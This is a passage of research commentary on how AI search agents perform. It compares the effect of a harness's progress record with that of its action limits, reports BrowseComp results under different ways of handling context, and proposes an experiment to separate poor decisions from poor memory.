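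In the ablations, the record of the model's progress mattered much more than the limits on its actions, which are the part of the harness that steers it. Removing the limits lowered performance by only 2.3 points, compared with 29.6 points for the record, though the larger figure may overstate the record's effect. After reading a clear account of its progress, the model mostly chose sensible next steps on its own.

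On BrowseComp, too, changing what a model sees of its own history can change its score a lot. Steel.dev lists Qwen3.5-397B at 78.6% when the harness discards the history and 69.0% when it condenses the history with simple context folding. Keeping less worked better, so clutter may be a bigger problem than forgetting. The difference was much smaller for Kimi K3, which scored 91.2% when the harness compressed its history at 300,000 tokens and 90.4% when the model kept up to a million tokens with no context management. This may be because stronger models cope better with a long history.

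But H-Search's record also contains an explicit query plan, so an ablation that removes the record can't separate the effect of the plan from the effect of the memory. The harness also helped GLM-5.2 far more than GPT-OSS-120B. If poor memory were the main problem for every model, both should have gained substantially. GPT-OSS-120B may write weaker queries, which a better record wouldn't fix.

Poor memory also can't explain failures in short searches. The agents that Zhang, Wan and colleagues tested kept querying a useless tool while everything relevant was still in the text, so their decisions were at fault. ReaLM-Retrieve's gains came in runs that averaged fewer than two searches, where the model had little to lose track of.

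The model's decisions and its record of the search are probably both deficient, in different parts of a search. Models often decide badly when to search and when to stop, even when they have all the information they need. In longer searches, a disorganised history adds to the problem, and a good record removes much of it. Researchers could test this directly by giving the same model a plain history, a record of evidence without a plan, and a record with a plan, and comparing its answers on questions that need tens of searches.

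Developers may not need to keep the record outside the model. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, GPT-6 Astra can write notes that carry over when its context window fills up, and it can search earlier windows for details missing from the notes. OpenAI introduced this as an experimental feature for long coding sessions. If models learn to keep such notes equally well during web research, a harness like H-Search will help less.
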